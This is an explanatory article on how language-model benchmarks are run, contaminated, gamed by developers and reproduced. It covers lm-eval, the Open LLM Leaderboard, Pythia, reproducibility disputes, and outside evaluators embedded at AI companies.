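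A faulty scoring program lowers the highest score a model can reach in the same way. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found that lm-eval's scorer for MATH accepted only about 70% of the benchmark's own reference solutions. They fixed the scorer with lm-eval's developers and warn that scores from before 23 August 2025 may be wrong.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face's public ranking went through all of these problems in about two years. It began in 2023, when a team at the company couldn't reproduce the published results it wanted to compare with its own. The team ran a few models itself and put the scores online. Clémentine Fourrier, who became the lead maintainer, said in Latent Space's *Benchmarks 201* that the original team had chosen the tests that appeared in every paper. By mid-2024 the leaderboard had scored about 7,400 models, most of them submitted by users, and startups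 were writing to thank Fourrier because a high rank had helped them raise money.

High ranks were valuable, and some were misleading. Several little-known models near the top did much worse on GSM1k, which Zhang and colleagues took as evidence that they were mainly gaming GSM8K. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* reported that some fine-tuning datasets included GSM8K and TruthfulQA, another of the leaderboard's tests. Answer format also affected ranks, because the software stopped reading GSM8K responses at the first colon. Several models, mostly from the Chinese company 01.AI, scored 0 as a result. A developer could therefore gain places by adapting a model's style to the software. The best models had also reached human level on three of the tests, including MMLU.

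In June 2024, Hugging Face replaced all the tests with six harder ones. It thanked Schoelkopf by name for helping to update lm-eval for the new version. It also changed how it averaged the results, so that guessing earns nothing:

normalised score = 100 × (score − chance) / (100 − chance)

When scores are rescaled so that random guessing earns zero, a raw score of 30% becomes 6.7 on GPQA, which has four options per question, and 22.2 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten. The top model averaged 43 on the new tests, which left room for improvement, and some models moved by as many as 50 places in the ranking. Latent Space thought overfitting or contamination was the most likely reason for these moves. But the new tests also covered different skills, so a fall in rank doesn't prove either.

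The new version also had scoring problems. In February 2025, Hugging Face rescored 3,751 submissions because its program had been rejecting correct answers to the hardest MATH problems, according to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*. The average score on those problems rose by 4.66 points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking. The leaderboard closed a month later. By then it had evaluated about 11,000 models, according to Fourrier's website.

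burtenshaw, the Hugging Face user who posted the news, recommended Chatbot Arena as the first place to look for the best model. In the Arena, people compare two models' answers to their own prompts, so there is no answer key to leak. Developers can still tune a model to please the voters. In April 2025 the Arena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference, in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes.

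### Why benchmark scores are hard to predict

To estimate how long a replacement test will last, its designers need to predict how larger models will score on it. Developers can predict quite accurately how average log-likelihood will improve with more computing, but benchmark accuracy is much less predictable. Schoelkopf helped investigate the reason in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). They used lm-eval to run five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks.

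Their explanation is that accuracy depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options as well as the right one. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 and three wrong answers 0.2 each, it is correct, but if one wrong answer gets the whole remaining 0.6, it is wrong. The invented numbers below show how this could affect a single question as a model grows.

| Model | Right answer | Strongest wrong answer | Other two wrong answers, total | Right answer's share of the four | Result |
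|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 50% | Correct |
| Medium | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 30% | Wrong |
| Large | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 50% | Correct |

The right answer becomes more probable at every step, but the result goes from correct to wrong and back. The probabilities of the options can add up to less than 1 because the model could also write something else.

To measure the damage, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues calculated how closely models' scores on each question correlated with the computing used to train them. On ARC Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-likelihood of the right answer. Only about 40% did when the score was the right answer's share of the probability assigned to the options, and the correlations were weaker still for accuracy. The INCITE model family behaved somewhat differently from the rest,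 and the team suspected that benchmark questions had contaminated its training data.

Averaging over many questions doesn't necessarily solve the problem. A model loses a mark only when a wrong option becomes more probable than the right one, so the average probability of the wrong options is a poor guide to how many marks it will lose. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest predicting the probability of each wrong option on each question, but they did not show that this works. They also mention earlier work that found clearer trends after combining dozens of benchmarks, so the difficulty may be greatest for individual tests. They tested models of up to 13 billion parameters, using only multiple-choice questions, so the mechanism doesn't explain surprises on tests where the model writes its own answer.

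### Fresh and hidden questions

New questions are the most direct remedy for leaks, since a model can't have memorised a problem written after its training ended. But they are expensive. Zhang and colleagues discarded more than 40% of the problems they paid people to write, and those were only school arithmetic. Changing the numbers in existing problems is cheaper, but it produces only a small part of what a test could cover. Researchers also need to check that each new set is as hard as the last, because otherwise a change in score may come from the questions rather than the models.

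Hidden questions stay useful for longer, but Sutawika and Schoelkopf say only that they "can help a bit". Testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to the company that runs it. Zhang and colleagues had to do this with GSM1k, which they otherwise kept private, so they held back some extra problems in case the rest leaked. They also promised to publish the set by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%. Fourrier said that institutions from certain countries had asked for the hidden answers to GAIA, a test for agents that she helped to build, and that her team refused. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find errors like those in MMLU.

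Neither remedy deals with task contamination, because a model trained on a type of question will do well on new questions of that type. The remedies also don't prevent saturation. The best models already scored over 95% on GSM8K by June 2024, and new problems of the same difficulty would not separate them any better. Testers need harder questions for that, but those become saturated too, as is starting to happen with ARC-AGI-3.

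## Why should evaluation tools be open, and what can outsiders check with them?

Schoelkopf wants testers to publish almost everything about how they got a score, other than the test questions, which secrecy can protect. She told the Mozilla Foundation that you shouldn't trust the results in a paper unless you can replicate them and "see the numbers yourself".

With open code and data, readers can rerun a test on the same model to check that the developer reported the score accurately. Even if the scores match, the test may contain wrong answers or leaked questions. Readers can also look for those faults, and change a setting to see how much the score changes.

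### What testers should publish

Biderman and colleagues ask researchers to release their full test code, with the exact prompts and a link to the exact version of the software. They ask researchers who can't release the code to at least publish the prompts. The prompts printed in papers are often wrong or hard to match to the code, because the writers have tidied them up for readers. Sutawika and Schoelkopf show two slightly different versions of a prompt for HumanEval, a programming test, that produce significantly different scores because of how the text splits into tokens.

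Biderman and colleagues also want testers to use the same prompts for every model unless they have a good reason not to, and to disclose how much work they put into improving the prompts. They advise against copying scores from other papers unless the code was identical. They suggest reading a small batch of the model's answers before a full run, because catching a bug early saves time and computing.

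They also recommend publishing the model's answers to every question. Other researchers can then apply a different scoring rule without paying to run the model again, and the answers remain available after a company withdraws the model. Published answers also make comparisons more precise. Suppose two models score 80% and 82% on the same 1,000 questions. A reader who has only those totals has to treat them as independent, and the margin of error on the gap is

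1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20/1,000 + 0.82 × 0.18/1,000) ≈ 3.4 points

so the two-point gap could easily be chance. Now suppose the published answers show that both models were right or both were wrong on 960 questions, only the better model was right on 30, and only the weaker one on 10. The margin of error falls to

1.96 × √(30 + 10 − 20²/1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 1.2 points

and the gap is no longer easy to put down to chance. lm-eval can save the answers that this calculation needs.

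None of this is compulsory, and Sutawika and Schoelkopf say the field has no standard for what a complete report of a test should include. Many papers give little information about their methods. Researchers who try to describe theirs can easily leave out something important, because much of the knowledge comes from experience and nobody has written it down. On her website, Schoelkopf lists creating such standards among her research interests.

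### One program for many tests

Researchers who want to compare models on several benchmarks have to either rewrite each test, which tends to introduce small differences, or install and debug dozens of separate programs. Biderman and colleagues call this the "orchestration problem", and lm-eval is their solution. Biderman told Mozilla that the main priority was a single place where someone with a new model could run hundreds of tests.

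A shared program also helps people who write benchmarks. If they add their test to lm-eval, others run that version and don't have to reconstruct the test from a paper. Sharing the program also makes some experiments much easier. BigScience added a library of prompts to its copy of lm-eval and reported how each model's scores varied across them, whereas most papers give a single score. Biderman and colleagues acknowledge that few others have done this, although it would deal directly with prompt sensitivity.

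Other projects give testers less freedom. Biderman and colleagues contrast lm-eval with programs such as Stanford's HELM, which prescribe which tests to run and how. OLMES, a standard that Gu and colleagues proposed in 2024, also fixes the details of a test in advance. Sutawika and Schoelkopf's ICML tutorial shows why such a standard is useful. They label a set of results from the OLMES paper by format, either cloze prompts or lettered options, and put a question mark after two of the labels, apparently because they weren't sure which format had been used.

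A fixed standard makes scores comparable by default, but everyone depends on its designers having chosen well. lm-eval lets researchers test those choices, but two teams that both report using it may have run different tests. Readers therefore need the configuration as well as the name of the software.

Agents are harder to test with a shared program because they use tools and act over many steps. Sutawika and Schoelkopf left agents out of the main part of their tutorial, but said that tests need to become less static because people use models interactively. Inspect, another open-source framework, supports more of this kind of testing. *Evals*, a list of talks that includes one by Schoelkopf, describes Inspect as suitable for both simple benchmarks and highly complex tests.

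### Working out how Mistral tested Mixtral

Mistral AI published a score for Mixtral-8x7B on ARC Challenge, the harder part of the school science test, using 25 solved examples in the prompt, but didn't say how it had presented the questions. Biderman and colleagues could not reproduce the score with the standard cloze prompt. When they listed the options beside letters and scored the letters, they got results consistent with the published figure.

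The inference is strong because, in the team's experiment without solved examples, Mixtral's scores in the two formats differed by almost 25 points, far more than sampling error could explain.

But a consistent score doesn't establish the whole method. With log-likelihood scoring, anyone using the same prompt, examples and model should get almost exactly the same number. An approximate match suggests that the general format is right, but it doesn't show which 25 examples Mistral used or in what order. Another format that the team didn't try might also fit. Switching between the two formats in lm-eval means changing two lines of a configuration file, so Mistral could have spared outsiders this work by publishing a few details.

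### Models that outsiders can't test

Biderman and colleagues could investigate Mixtral because Mistral had released the model. Companies never released some models that researchers use as reference points, such as Google's PaLM, so other researchers can only quote the developer's figures. The 2024 version of the paper calls these figures "unverified". The revision of 31 May 2026 compares the situation to developers grading their own homework.

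Paid access solves only part of the problem. The model a company sells may differ from the one in its published results, and outsiders may have no way to tell. Many companies hide the probabilities that log-likelihood tests need, so outsiders can't repeat the ARC experiment on their models. Some offer only a chat product with personalisation, safety controls or extra tools, so a tester measures the whole product rather than the language model inside it. Companies also withdraw models, as OpenAI did with code-davinci-002 in January 2024. According to Biderman and colleagues, this made at least hundreds of studies impossible to reproduce.

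Cost is another barrier, and it has grown with the move to agents. One run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $26,000, so a university group could copy the benchmark's code and still be unable to afford the run.

Access to a model can lead to quick corrections. On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, head of the startup HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, a modified version of Meta's Llama 3.1, as "the world's top open-source model". Outside testers soon struggled to reproduce the scores, and some people accused Shumer of fraud, according to VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post mortem report*. A failed replication can't settle that accusation by itself, because a faulty upload, a different prompt or an invented score could each produce the same mismatch in scores. Investigators would need the original code and answers to tell which had happened.

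### Open training data and Pythia

Outsiders can't search for leaked test questions without the training data, even if they have the code and the model. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) examined 30 language models and found that only nine had enough published information for outsiders to judge how far the training data overlapped with the tests. OLMo, GPT-NeoX, StarCoder 2 and RedPajama INCITE had open training data. For the other five, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, outsiders had to rely on the developers' published reports of overlap.

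Schoelkopf and her co-authors found INCITE's benchmark results odd enough to suspect contamination. Because its training data is public, anyone can search it for the test questions. With a closed model, researchers have to use indirect evidence, such as the dates of the problems it can solve. The same paper cites a test in which GPT-4 solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. This strongly suggests memorisation, but the newer problems could also have been harder.

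Pythia, the suite of models that Schoelkopf co-led, is even more open. EleutherAI says Pythia "made training itself a subject of study". The models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and all were trained on public text in the same order. EleutherAI released 154 snapshots of each model, along with tools for reconstructing what text it had been trained on at any point.

Suppose a test question appears once in the training text, halfway through. A researcher can test the last snapshot before that point and the first one after it, then test later ones to see whether any gain fades. Researchers in the planted-question experiments trained models specially to answer this kind of question, but with Pythia much of the training is already done. Schoelkopf and colleagues used the suite in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023), which investigated whether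 developers can predict what a large model will memorise before they finish training it.

Pythia's models are small and old by current standards, so results from them may not hold for the best commercial models. Researchers can still use them to find out whether an effect exists and how it develops, which they can't learn from a closed model's score.

EleutherAI has also tried to open up the research process. In *EleutherAI*, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) describe doing research entirely in public, so that anyone can watch and contribute at every stage. This lets outsiders not only replicate results but also object to a test before anyone has published a score from it.

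### A reply to the *New York Times*

Published research and public code can also help outsiders check journalists' claims. On 21 February 2024 the *New York Times* reported that the Chinese company 01.AI had built its model Yi-34B on technology from Meta's Llama. EleutherAI published a reply arguing that the newspaper had misread a discussion on Hugging Face. Schoelkopf (2024) links to the reply in her CV, where she says she assisted in guiding policy and journalism.

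In that discussion, a user had asked 01.AI to rename two components of Yi-34B so that software written for Llama 2 would work with it. EleutherAI explained that such names are only labels that programs need to find the parts of a model. Yi used the same design as Llama 2, but Meta hadn't invented the design's main features. For example, researchers at Google had first published the activation function in 2020, and in 2021 researchers at the Chinese company Zhuiyi Technology had first published the method for tracking word positions.

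Readers can check this part of the argument against the original papers. EleutherAI also argued that training data is the main difference between language models, and that 01.AI had developed its own English and Chinese dataset. The evidence for the claim about the dataset is weaker, because it comes from 01.AI's own description of its work. Meta had also disclosed few details of its data, so outsiders couldn't compare the two datasets directly.

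### Objections to open, shared tests

Publishing a test makes it easier for the questions to end up in training data. Sutawika and Schoelkopf accept this, and a footnote on their slide headed "Share, share, share!" tells testers to hold out an extra private test set. That is a sensible compromise, but outsiders can rerun only the public part. Testers also need to be careful when they publish a model's answers, since these often repeat the question. A large gap between the public and private scores would be a useful warning of leaks, provided the two sets are equally hard.

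A shared program can also spread a mistake to everyone who uses it, as lm-eval's faulty MATH scorer did to every team that relied on it. Separate programs would contain different mistakes, and disagreements between their results could reveal them, much as mismatched MMLU scores revealed the differences between three versions of that test.

Biderman and colleagues use version numbers, saved answers and manual checks to limit this problem. These measures make mistakes easier to find and correct, though somebody still has to look for them. The MMLU case suggests that it is best to have several open programs, so that researchers can compare both the scores and the code. If every group used lm-eval, they might all get the same wrong result.

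Consistency also doesn't make a test meaningful. Biderman and colleagues say they designed lm-eval to give consistent measurements whether or not a benchmark is valid, meaning that the benchmark measures what its users care about, and they leave the choice of test to the researcher. A popular default can still influence that choice, and it gives developers a fixed target, as the Open LLM Leaderboard showed.

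When lm-eval's maintainers choose defaults, they give priority to model trainers' usual practices, because outsiders often have to copy a trainer's procedure to get comparable scores. However, this lets the developers whose models are being compared help set the rules, and those developers have an interest in formats that produce high scores.

The 2024 paper gives a different order of preference, starting with the method in the paper that introduced the benchmark. But many benchmarks are older than the practice of testing models with prompts, so their creators' methods don't fit current models. Among the well-known tests that Biderman and colleagues list, common practice matches the original method only for MMLU and MATH. For older tests, they used the method from the first paper that converted the benchmark into prompts. For ARC, that was OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, so a commercial developer's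 choice became the default under that rule as well.

Using the model trainers' evaluation format is reasonable for comparing a new model with published scores. It is less suitable for deciding which model is better, because companies may have adopted the format because it suited their own models. Users can change lm-eval's defaults and run a second format to check whether the result depends on the format.

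### Evaluators inside the companies

By late 2026, some outside evaluators could examine models and evidence that developers hadn't released. OpenAI had let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. In October 2026 Anthropic went further and began giving six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, access similar to an Anthropic employee's. They received Anthropic equipment and workspace and could use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

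In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help people do harm. It wants outside evaluators to see that information and share their evidence and conclusions with the public. Anthropic can't veto reports by METR, one of these evaluators, but it can require narrow redactions.

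An early report shows how much those redactions can remove. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

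In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to serve as embedded assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

These arrangements give evaluators access to evidence that open software can't provide, such as unreleased models and internal records. But they don't let readers replicate the findings. Readers of METR's report have to trust METR's judgement of material they can't see. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently.

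Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Embedded evaluators could make their work more repeatable by running a public test on an unreleased model and publishing the code, settings and the model's answers. Readers could then recalculate the score, and run the same test on the model if the company later released it.
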